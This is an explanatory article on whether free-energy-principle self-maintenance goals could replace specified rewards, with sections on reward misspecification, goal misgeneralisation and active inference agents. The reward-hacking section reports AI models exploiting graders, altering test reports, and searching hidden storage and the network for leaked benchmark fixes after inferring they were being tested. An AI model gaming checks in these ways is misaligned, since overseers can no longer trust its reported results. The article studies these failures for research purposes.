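# Could self-maintenance goals from the free energy principle avoid reward misspecification in AI agents?

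## What goes wrong with specified rewards, and what is the proposed alternative?

The free energy principle is an idea from theoretical neuroscience and physics that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed since about 2005. It holds that any system that persists as a distinct thing, such as a cell or an animal, can be described as if it were minimising variational free energy, a computable stand-in for how improbable the system's observations are under its own model of the world. A system that keeps its free energy low tends to stay in its characteristic states, which are the ones it usually occupies while it remains the kind of system it is. For a human body, these include a core temperature near 37 °C.

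Active inference turns the free energy principle into a method for building agents that perceive and act by minimising free energy. Some of its supporters argue that such agents would have their own goals and would avoid a long-standing problem in AI, which is that engineers find it very hard to write down what they want. Judging this argument requires knowing what goes wrong with reinforcement learning, the usual method.

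### Rewards that miss what the designer wanted

Reinforcement learning shapes a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number. Training then makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. In the notation of de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, the reward is $R(x_t, u_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $u_t$ is the action. The agent's target is the expected sum

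$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(x_t, u_t)\right],$$

where the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

The reward function for chess is easy to specify because the rules define who has won. No rule book defines a tidy kitchen or a helpful answer, so the designer uses a stand-in. The stand-in is often a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs and then scores new ones.

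*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises the resulting gap. Let $r^*(o)$ be the value the designer places on an outcome $o$, and $\hat r(o)$ the value the specified reward gives it. If $\rho(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$, the agent picks the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises $\sum_o \rho(o \mid \pi)\,\hat r(o)$, but the designer gets $\sum_o \rho(o \mid \hat\pi)\,r^*(o)$. Reward misspecification means that the reward function fails to express what its designer wanted, so $\hat r$ differs from $r^*$. Reward hacking means scoring well on the specified reward in a way the designer did not intend. An error in how $\hat r$ values a hard-to-reach outcome does no harm until an agent is capable enough to reach it, and a good optimiser seeks out the outcomes that $\hat r$ overvalues.

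The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, describes a case at OpenAI in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). One of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Language models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, and their outputs were used to train newer models. Several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

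Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes three ways, drawn from earlier work, that a stand-in reward can go wrong. The reward may measure the right properties but weight them badly, measure a different property instead of the right one, or measure the right properties over too narrow a range of cases.

### Tampering with the reward channel

An agent with enough access can interfere with the sensors or log files that supply even a well-chosen reward function's inputs, or with the function's code in memory. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, repeats the standard example of a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its sensors register no mess. The robot can avoid looking into messy rooms, which is reward hacking. It can also switch off its camera, which is tampering with the channel that carries information to the reward function.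 Rewriting the reward function itself would be a more direct form of tampering.

Kiefer and Fourie both classify tampering as reward hacking, as does much of the literature. Keeping it separate is useful in practice because a designer can respond to the unvisited rooms by rewarding coverage of the whole house, but a more careful formula helps much less when the robot controls the formula's inputs.

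### The right reward and the wrong goal

In the third kind of failure, the reward is correct but the agent still learns to pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random instead, the agent ran to the right-hand end as competently as before and generally ignored the coin.

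The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. But going right earned the same reward on every training level, so training could not separate the two goals, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues define it formally for an agent with reward $R$ that scores badly in a new environment while it appears to optimise some other reward $R'$. To make "appears" precise, they compare the probability of the agent's path $\tau$ under two explanations. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, averages over agents that pursue various possible rewards, and the second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averages over policies that pursue nothing in particular. If $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed, which rules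 out an agent that merely gets stuck, and low reward then means that the goal is wrong.

Scores alone can make this failure look like partial success. In a later paper titled *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and the trained agent kept moving to the right, past coins off its route.

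In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in a three-dimensional world where an agent earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent had an expert partner to follow. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward.

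Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun by placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels. They did not need to change the reward function, which was already correct. A method that eliminated specification errors could therefore leave misgeneralisation unchanged. This also applies to a free energy objective if the agent learns its behaviour from limited experience.

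### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking still occurs in recent language models. METR, an independent testing organisation, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs across a broad suite of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on a set of machine-learning research tasks, and it occurred in every run of one of them. METR suspects the rate was higher partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function on the research tasks.

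Reward hacking rates in later tests vary widely and depend heavily on what options the test gives the model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates range from 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which both still succeeded on more than 86% of tasks. Rates were higher on a set of impossible coding problems, which a model could pass only by hacking. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of these problems, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the same test were higher, at 45.0% and 37.5%.

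In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tried to remove the opportunity to cheat. He gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, and ran each model three times per task. Each task was a bug or missing feature that the project's developers had since addressed. The models could read the code but not change it, the network was off, and Gui had removed every later version from the project's history so that the official fix was unavailable. Nearly every model still looked for it. One of DeepSeek's models reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be accessible. It then searched the project's hidden storage, tried the network and searched the disk for a second copy of the code. At least one of the eight main models looked for the fix on 18 of the 20 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately as a baseline, made no attempts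 that he counts as cheating. He did not test OpenAI's GPT models.

Gui thinks the searching is a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where the answer did leak. This inference is plausible, but he saw only the runs, not the training. If he is right, a flawed reward in training leaves habits that remain after the flaw is gone, and reward hacking is harder to separate from misgeneralisation in practice than in theory.

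*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training can produce the behaviour. It uses a coding environment based on a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which the model has to write programs that pass hidden tests and the grader has flaws. A submission can return an object that counts as equal to any answer, end the test process with a success code, or alter the test report, which is tampering in the strict sense. The instructions describe these flaws and forbid exploiting them. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B showed effectively no hacking at the start, but after 360 steps of reinforcement learning in this environment it exploited the grader frequently.

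Marklund and colleagues point out that most published examples of misspecified rewards are benign and that designers can usually patch the objective, but they are concerned about much more capable agents. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective over outcomes brings about catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The result covers both handwritten objectives and those learned from human feedback. The conditions are open to dispute, but the theorem explains why some researchers would rather change the kind of objective than keep correcting it.

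### The proposal and the two claims inside it

The proposal is to replace the designer's reward with the objective of self-maintenance, so that the agent acts to remain the kind of system it is. A bacterium does this without anyone writing it a reward function. It keeps its chemistry within the range it needs to remain a bacterium, partly by swimming towards sugar.

In its strongest form, the argument for self-maintenance goals is that a reward function describes what somebody else wants, and a capable agent will find the places where the description fails to match the wish. An agent whose objective is its own continued organisation would have no such description to exploit. The same objective would serve for every task, so engineers would not have to design a new reward, with new mistakes, for each job. It would also give the agent targets to stay near instead of a score to increase without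 limit, so at some point the agent would have done enough. An agent that wrecked its own sensors would be damaging what it exists to maintain.

De Vries, an engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, defends the engineering version. He objects that standard reinforcement learning requires a person to design a reward that works in every condition a robot may meet, and gives the agent no principled way to represent uncertainty about whether that reward is right. He says an active inference agent minimises one fixed quantity and can learn the parameters of its preferences from experience. But he grants that the practitioner still specifies the preference model, and that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated". In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) proposes replacing external rewards with an intrinsic drive to minimise free energy, using a large language model as the agent's model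 of the world. Kiefer attributes reward hacking to a lack of motivation that arises within the agent, and doubts that ordinary software can supply it.

The proposal contains two claims. The first, the ownership claim, is that the agent's goals are its own. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes rewards as belonging to the environment in reinforcement learning but as "intrinsic to the agent" in active inference. Fourie argues, on the contrary, that the ends of AI systems in general come from design, training and deployment, much as a bed's purpose comes from the people who make and use it.

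The other claim, about safety, is that such goals are less exposed to specification error. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison of the two methods, claims that active inference "bypasses" the problem of badly specified rewards because prior beliefs about preferred outcomes replace the reward function. "Bypasses" is too strong, because those prior beliefs have to come from somewhere, and they too can weight outcomes badly, track the wrong property or cover too few cases.

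Either claim could be true while the other is false. A wolf's goals are its own by any ordinary standard, and nobody misspecified them because nobody specified them, but they still conflict with the shepherd's. Similarly, a household robot whose goals were truly its own might have no interest in kitchen work, and it would then be further from what its designer wanted than a robot with a slightly faulty reward.

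A controller that keeps a water tank between 40% and 60% full has a goal set entirely by the engineer who typed in the numbers. If the numbers are somewhat wrong, the tank settles at a somewhat wrong level and the pump stops, whereas a controller rewarded for every litre would keep pumping and flood the building. A target range therefore gives some protection against error even when the goal is not the controller's own.

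In Wen's main example, a laboratory assistant handles chemicals carefully because its preference distribution, the part of the model that encodes what the agent aims for, includes "avoid spilling corrosive reagents". Wen counts this as an intrinsic preference, though it reads like a safety rule that a person specified.

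## What does the free energy principle say about systems that persist?

Supporters of self-maintenance goals would derive an agent's preferences from what the agent must do to persist, instead of having a person write them down. They appeal to the free energy principle for the mathematics. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) assume that a thing exists and work out what it must be doing, whereas many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist.

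### From random motion to a steady state

The derivation begins with a list of numbers, $x$, that describes a system together with its surroundings. The numbers change partly by rule and partly at random:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega.$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change, the flow $f(x)$ is the rule, and $\omega$ is random noise with covariance $2\Gamma$, so a larger $\Gamma$ means stronger noise.

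Body temperature is a simple example. Suppose it drifts back towards 37 °C at a speed proportional to its distance from 37, so that $f(x) = -k(x-37)$, while exercise, meals and draughts push it up and down at random. The exact temperature at a given future time is unpredictable, but the fraction of time it spends near each value settles into a bell curve around 37. The variance of the curve is $\Gamma/k$, so if $\Gamma = 0.25k$, the standard deviation is 0.5 °C.

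This fixed curve is the steady-state density, $p(x)$, and a system's characteristic states are those where it is high. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, compare the density to a phenotype, a recognisable pattern that lasts for a while. They also point out that the theory takes the density's existence as an axiom. The derivation does not explain how a body came to hold 37 °C or guarantee that it will keep doing so.

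Living things have non-equilibrium steady states because a body must use energy to stay in the same state. Many nonliving systems have them too. Millidge and colleagues mention the convection cells that form in a heated liquid and the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that oscillates until its ingredients run out.

Brain recordings fit the non-equilibrium part of this picture. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compare a recording with the same recording run backwards. The two would look statistically alike at equilibrium, but in brains they differ. The difference is larger during mental tasks than at rest, and smaller in sleep and under anaesthetic drugs. Because brain dynamics vary in this way, a single fixed density is an idealisation that can only hold over some chosen timescale.

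### Surprisal

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of probability, $\Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$, so improbable states have high surprisal. For a body temperature with density $N(37, 0.5^2)$,

$$\Im(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-37}{0.5}\right)^2 + \ln\left(0.5\sqrt{2\pi}\right).$$

The second term is about 0.23 at every temperature. The first is zero at 37 °C and 8 at 39 °C, which is four standard deviations above the mean. Surprisal is therefore about 0.23 nats at 37 °C and 8.23 at 39 °C (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Both figures would be 0.59 higher in Fahrenheit, so only the difference between them is meaningful. A difference of 8 nats means that 39 °C is about 3,000 times less likely than 37 °C. A temperature of 39 °C has high surprisal for this body even if the patient expected the fever, because surprisal doesn't measure the feeling of surprise.

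The slope of the surprisal curve at temperature $x$ is $(x-37)/0.25$. Multiplying it by $-\Gamma$, which is $-0.25k$, gives $-k(x-37)$, the drift the example started with. Apart from the noise, then, the temperature always moves toward lower surprisal. It must, because noise constantly spreads the states out, and the density can stay fixed only if the drift gathers them in again at the same rate.

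With several variables the flow has a second part:

$$f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla\Im(x).$$

The term with $\Gamma$ moves the system toward lower surprisal, as before. The term with $Q$, an antisymmetric matrix, moves the system around a contour of equal surprisal. Physicists call this circulation solenoidal flow, and a steady state that has it is non-equilibrium in the mathematical sense. If $Q$ varies with the system's state, the formula needs a correction term. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) connect solenoidal flow with biological rhythms such as breathing.

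### The Markov blanket

So far $x$ has included the surroundings. To pick out a thing, the theory sorts the variables into external states $\eta$, internal states $\mu$, and blanket states $b$ that lie between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, which internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which external states do not directly influence. It is a Markov blanket if

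$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b).$$

Someone who knows the blanket states learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. For a bacterium, Friston, Da Costa and Parr suggest the cell surface as the sensory states and the protein filaments just beneath it as the active states. For a robot, the obvious candidates are its sensor readings and motor commands.

In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) argues that Markov blankets nest inside one another, from single neurons up to brains, commuters and cities, and that no scale is privileged. A warehouse robot, its control software and the fleet it belongs to might each count as a thing that persists. An engineer who wants a self-maintaining system would have to choose which of these it should maintain.

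### Free energy as a stand-in for surprisal

A system has no direct way to compute how improbable its sensory states are, because that would mean adding up every external situation that could have produced them. Variational free energy avoids the sum by using a belief, $q(\eta)$, which is a probability distribution over external states:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln q(\eta) - \ln p(\eta, b)\right] = -\ln p(b) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid b)\right].$$

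The generative model is the joint distribution $p(\eta, b)$ over hidden causes and the observations they produce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the belief is from the exact Bayesian posterior $p(\eta \mid b)$. This divergence is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprisal, and the two are equal when the belief equals that posterior.

A small case shows this at work. Suppose a heater is either on or off, with a prior probability of 0.5 each. A sensor reads "warm" with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.2 if it is off. The sensor now reads "warm". The probability of that reading is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, so its surprisal is $-\ln 0.55$, or 0.598. The free energy depends on what the system believes about the heater:

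| Belief that the heater is on | Free energy | Excess over surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (belief left at the prior) | 0.857 | 0.260 |
| 0.70 | 0.639 | 0.041 |
| 0.818 (exact posterior) | 0.598 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.675 | 0.077 |

Updating the belief to the exact posterior of $0.45/0.55$ removes all the excess free energy, and a belief more confident than that adds some back. No belief can bring free energy below 0.598 while the sensor reads "warm". Lowering it further would require a different, more probable reading, which requires action.

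Variational free energy differs from the free energy of physics, which is the energy available to do work. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that Friston's early writings often conflated the two. Their formulas have the same form, and in some physical settings the divergence term corresponds to energy that a system loses as heat while it relaxes towards equilibrium. But a program can reduce its variational free energy without reducing the electricity its processor uses. Machine-learning researchers routinely use variational free energy with its sign reversed and call it the evidence lower bound.

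The last step of the derivation joins belief to motion. For each blanket state there is an average internal state and a distribution of external states that go with it. If the average internal states map smoothly onto those distributions, a theorist can treat each one as encoding a belief about the outside. The average flow of the internal and active states is then approximately

$$f \approx (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla F,$$

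which is a descent on free energy with some circulation added. Changes in the internal states count as perception because they adjust the belief, and changes in the active states count as action because they alter what the senses will receive. Friston, Da Costa and Parr stress that this reading holds only on average, much as neuroscientists average many responses to one stimulus before they see a pattern.

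### Behaving as if, and having an objective

The temperature example began with the rule that pulls the body back to 37 °C. The density followed from that rule, and surprisal from the density. Rewriting the rule as a descent on surprisal was correct, but it added no new cause. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains "as if" as a mathematical equivalence that is open to several interpretations. He writes that the moon moves exactly as if it were a featureless sphere, and that at a suitable scale the activity of neurons is exactly an inference process. Friston, Da Costa and Parr write more bluntly that the principle is only a claim that one can read what systems do as approximate inference, not that systems minimise free energy on their way to a steady state.

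Anyone can compute a variational free energy for a system, whether or not the system performs inference, as Pearson (2026) notes in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* Pearson simulated two reacting chemicals that form spots on a surface. The spots feed, compete, grow, divide and die. Pearson built a variational free energy for them from statistics of their interiors, surroundings and boundaries. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, as a free energy theorist might hope. But a crude measure of how far each spot's profile was from the average profile gave almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.934, and the two equations that drive the simulation contain no beliefs and no free energy. The rise and fall is therefore not evidence that the spots perform inference.

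An agent has free energy as its objective when part of it computes free energy and selects beliefs or actions because they reduce it. An engineer can inspect that computation, implement it incorrectly or replace it. The free energy principle alone gives no reason to expect such a computation in a bacterium, a chemical spot or a trained neural network.

The principle describes whatever density a system has, whether the agent is good or bad, so it doesn't determine what an agent *should* aim at. A controller wired by mistake to hold a nursery at 50 °C has a density centred on 50 °C, so a comfortable 21 °C has very high surprisal. The controller reduces its surprisal just as well as a correctly wired one would. The same is true of the cleaning robot that avoids messy rooms. Once it has settled into the habit, tidy rooms are among its characteristic states and seeing a mess is improbable, so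 the reward hack keeps surprisal low.

The use of the principle becomes prescriptive when somebody chooses the density. In the method Friston, Da Costa and Parr describe, a designer writes down a generative model that represents a desired steady state, then solves the equations of motion so that the system approaches it. This is workable engineering, but the risk of misspecification returns because a designer chooses the steady state. An argument that goes from "everything that persists minimises free energy" to "an agent built to minimise free energy will have the right goals" switches from the descriptive use of the principle to the prescriptive one.

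### Does the derivation hold?

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined Friston's 2013 version of the argument and found that the literature used two definitions of a Markov blanket as if they were the same. Under the first, external states do not directly influence internal or active states, and internal states do not directly influence external or sensory states. The second is the statistical independence defined above. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy either definition without the other. Two variables with no direct link can still become correlated because effects travel around the loop between them and build up over time.

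Biehl and colleagues also found a counterexample to the theory's central result, the free energy lemma, in a system that satisfies both definitions of a blanket. According to the original lemma, there is always some belief, depending only on the internal states, for which the system's flow is a descent on free energy. Even where the lemma holds, they argue, the system's "belief" need not be correct, because its divergence from the exact posterior can be flat without being zero. A later version of the theory rules out more of the solenoidal flow. When they combined this restriction with the influence definition, they found that sensory states could no longer act directly on internal states, which makes it odd to call them sensory.

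In their reply to this critique, Friston, Da Costa and Parr agree that the two definitions differ and say the principle applies only where both hold, a restriction that early papers had not made explicit. They then give a general pattern of couplings that satisfies both, with no solenoidal flow between the agent's states (internal and active) and the rest. They argue that Biehl's examples fall outside this pattern and so do not refute the lemma. On incorrect beliefs, they answer that a gap between free energy and surprisal is harmless if it is the same size everywhere, because adding a constant does not change the gradient, but they admit that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They defend the result by narrowing it from all systems that persist to those with couplings of a particular form.

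*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* by Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examines how common such systems are. They chose the easiest case they could find, a linear system whose parts influence one another only weakly. If all the couplings have a strength of about 0.1, effects of that size leave the blanket intact. But the blanket states act on both the inside and the outside, which creates a dependence between the two proportional to the product of the couplings, or about 0.01. This dependence vanishes only if the numbers happen to cancel or the loop of influences has a special shape. Removing the unwanted solenoidal flow is harder still, because the environment has to influence the agent in the same way that the agent influences the environment, which is seldom true of living things.

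Aguilera and colleagues' second objection is that many papers confuse two averages. The derivation gives the average direction of motion over all occasions when the blanket is in a given state, but these papers treat it as the motion of the average state, which depends on the system's history. In the weak-coupling calculation, the two are equal only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it. In simulations with noise, the path reconstructed from the average flow drifted at random, while the real path did not. Aguilera and colleagues compare the weaker "on average" reading with the statement that organisms maximise fitness on average, which may be true of a population but helps very little in predicting what one animal will do next.

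In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves. They argue that Aguilera and colleagues misread how surprisal and free energy relate, especially where each reaches its minimum. Neither point implies that suitable systems are any less rare.

Newer versions of the principle rely less on a steady state. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues define probabilities over whole paths as well as over states. The surprisal of a path, which they call its action, is $\mathcal{A} = -\ln p(x[\tau] \mid x_0)$, where $x[\tau]$ is the trajectory and $x_0$ its starting point. The most likely path is the one the system would follow without noise. The path formulation suits organisms that grow and age, because it does not require them to return to the same states. *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, a 2026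 paper on product design, starts from the premises that a random dynamical system has a Markov blanket and that one can describe the system as if it had a generative model that it keeps updating. Under these premises, one can rewrite the system's equations as a descent on free energy plus circulation.

The path version still needs a blanket, and Pearson's main experiment tested whether the spots have one. Pearson measured the chemical concentration inside each spot and in a ring around it, in about 96,000 snapshots of spots, and found that the two shared 0.075 nats of information. Accounting for a good blanket should bring this close to zero, but accounting for the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge raised it to 0.130. Pearson's explanation is that this flow depends on the difference between inside and outside, so knowing the flow and the inside concentration gives information about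 the outside. Accounting for the concentrations at the edge instead lowered the figure slightly, to 0.061.

A thick blanket did work. When Pearson accounted for a band of surrounding chemicals about as wide as a spot's radius, almost no dependence remained between the spot and anything beyond the band. However, the same was true of patches with no spot, which needed only a thinner band. Blankets of this kind are a by-product of diffusion and do not single out things that maintain themselves. The study covers one chemical model in one regime, with no noise in its dynamics, whereas Friston's construction assumes noise. It is still the most direct test so far of the blanket condition in a system whose parts form, reproduce and die.

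None of this counts against an agent that engineers program to minimise free energy. Biehl and colleagues say their objections do not apply to approaches that assume such an agent from the start. A robot's designer also decides how it is wired, and so can build in the influence version of a blanket. But an agent that does not depend on the derivation gets no support from it either, so its safety has to be argued and tested like that of any other algorithm.

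### Is the principle too general to be useful?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, calls the principle "an unfalsifiable tautology" in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He objects to it as a theory of everything a brain does. He accepts the idea that the brain's cortex makes predictions and corrects them by something like Bayesian inference, since that might turn out to be false. He argues that whatever follows from the principle also follows from its premises, which he sums up as homeostasis and bodily integrity, so there is no need to mention the principle.

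Friston, Da Costa and colleagues concede that the free energy principle is "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action in mechanics, which supplies the equations for simulating a particular throw of a ball but not instructions for throwing one. Researchers get a falsifiable theory only when they commit to a specific generative model. Byrnes accepts that a tautology can be useful. His example is Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities. Physicists who tried to do without it would keep rediscovering it. But he has not found a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it.

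Byrnes supports his argument with a quiz about what happens if a thermostat's spring is sticky, if the heater needs a signal from two thermostats to start, or if the heater can come on only once an hour. People who think of the thermostat as a feedback controller can answer at once. Byrnes bets that people who think of it as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true would struggle. He also complains that this use of "predict" blurs the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer. In a passage added in December 2024, he adds that a person can want something without expecting it, or the reverse, which is awkward for any method that represents goals as predictions.

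Roman Leventov responds point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He thinks the principle is attractive because it is so general. Nobody knows what architecture future AI systems will have, so safety researchers need a vocabulary that covers all the candidates. He argues that control theory works well for machines that engineers design but gives an incomplete picture of systems that grow or train, such as brains and large neural networks. He cites DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which neurons in a dish, connected to a simulated game of *Pong*, improved within five minutes of play. The researchers drew on active inference to design the feedback, and Leventov finds the result hard to explain without it, though he grants that it should be possible. He adds that much of the criticism concerns work from before 2022 and overlooks the theory's shift to a formulation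 based on paths.

The thermostat quiz supports Byrnes's view for systems that already have a simpler description, but Leventov's case rests on systems that nobody has described more simply. DishBrain is some evidence that the framework can suggest good experiments, but it does not show that the neurons compute free energy.

The two are closer on where goals come from than the exchange suggests. Leventov observes that the path version of the principle concerns beliefs about the present, while agency requires beliefs about the future. Papers on the subject connect them by introducing expected free energy, a score for plans, but he finds this step unconvincing. He prefers to treat active inference as a theory inspired by the principle, not derived from it. On this view, active inference adds its own assumptions about where an agent's preferences come from and why the agent acts on them, so the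 principle does not have to explain either.

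## How is an agent built from the principle, and do its preferences differ from a reward?

An active inference agent contains a probability model of its world and a separate probability distribution that represents its goals. It chooses actions by comparing what it predicts with what it prefers. The simplest agents operate in worlds with a finite number of states and discrete time steps. Every part of such an agent is a table of numbers, so a reader can see exactly where the goals are specified.

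### The parts of the agent

The 2019 comparison *Active inference* builds an agent for FrozenLake, a game that reinforcement learning researchers use as a test. Its version is a grid of nine squares, numbered row by row. The agent starts on square 1 and has to fetch a Frisbee without falling into a hole. Either the Frisbee is on square 6 and the hole on square 8, or the other way round, and the agent starts without knowing which. An episode ends when the agent reaches one of those squares or has made 15 moves.

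The agent consists of four tables, which the literature labels with letters:

| Table | What it contains | In FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| A, the observation map | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | The agent observes its square and a positive, negative or neutral score, which depends on where the Frisbee is |
| B, the transition map | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | "Right" leads from square 1 to square 2; no action leads out of squares 6 and 8 or moves the Frisbee |
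| C, the preferences | The log-probability of each outcome in the preference distribution | 4 for a positive score, −4 for a negative one |
| D, the initial beliefs | The probability of each state at the start | Square 1 for certain, and 50% for each position of the Frisbee |

There are 18 hidden states, one for each combination of the nine squares and the Frisbee's two positions. Positive and negative scores differ by 8 nats in table C, so a positive score is about 3,000 ($e^8$) times as probable as a negative one in the preference distribution.

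Tables A, B and D belong to the generative model, but table C, which holds the preferences, does not. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues keep the preferences separate from the model's predictions, and point out that some earlier papers treated them as the same distribution. The free energy principle has a single density, but a working agent needs one distribution for what will probably happen and another for what it should bring about. This separation partly answers Byrnes's objection that a person can want something without expecting it. But it also means that the principle does not determine the values in table C, and in FrozenLake the researchers chose the 4 and the −4.

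### One turn of the loop

At each step the agent first infers what state it is in by adjusting its beliefs to minimise variational free energy, given its observations so far. If it steps onto square 6 and observes a negative score, its belief that the Frisbee is on square 8 rises from 0.5 to 1.

Next the agent scores its plans, each of which is a fixed sequence of actions, $\pi$. (The literature calls this a policy, but in reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.) For each plan, the agent uses table B to predict the states it would pass through and table A to predict what it would observe there. It compares these predictions with table C and gives the plan a score, the expected free energy $G(\pi)$, summed over the future steps. Lower scores are better.

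The agent then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$Q(\pi) \propto \exp\left(-G(\pi) - F(\pi)\right).$$

Here $F(\pi)$ is the variational free energy of the plan. It is low when the plan explains the observations so far, which matters for an agent that has to infer what it has been doing. Finally, the agent adds up the probabilities of the plans that recommend each action. It takes the action with the highest total, observes the result and starts again. Between episodes it can learn tables A and B, essentially by counting how often one thing followed another.

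*Active inference and learning* (2016) presents perception, action and learning as the minimisation of one quantity, variational free energy. This is true for the choice of plans because designers insert $\exp(-G)$ into the model as the agent's prior belief about which plans it will follow. Minimising variational free energy then makes the agent act on that prior, so its actions depend on $G$.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With four possible moves, there are 256 four-step plans and more than a billion fifteen-step plans. To limit the search, the FrozenLake agent drops any plan that is at least 128 times less probable than the best one. Larger agents search the tree of plans selectively or train a neural network to propose actions.

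### What the score contains

For one future step, with preferences over states, the expected free energy is

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(s)\right]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\,\mathrm{H}\left[P(o \mid s)\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \text{novelty}.$$

Risk measures how far the states the agent predicts under the plan are from the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is the agent's average uncertainty about what it would observe even if it knew the state, so it is high in a dark room and low in a well-lit one. Novelty is the amount the agent expects to learn about tables A and B, and it lowers the score of plans the agent has rarely tried.

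Ambiguity can outweigh a preference. The heater's sensor reads "warm" with probability 0.9 when the heater is on and 0.2 when it is off. The sensor is more predictable when the heater is on, so the ambiguity is 0.325 nats with the heater on and 0.500 with it off. Suppose an engineer slightly prefers the heater to be off and sets the preferences to 0.54 for off and 0.46 for on. If the agent can switch the heater reliably and has nothing left to learn, switching it off has a risk of 0.616 and a total score of 1.117. Switching it on has a risk of 0.777 and a total of 1.102, so the agent turns the heater on because that total is lower. A preference of 0.6 for off would prevent this, but to know that, the engineer has to consider the quality of the sensor when setting a preference about heating.

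When the preferences are over observations, one can also write the score, leaving novelty aside, as

$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln C(o)\right] - \text{information gain}.$$

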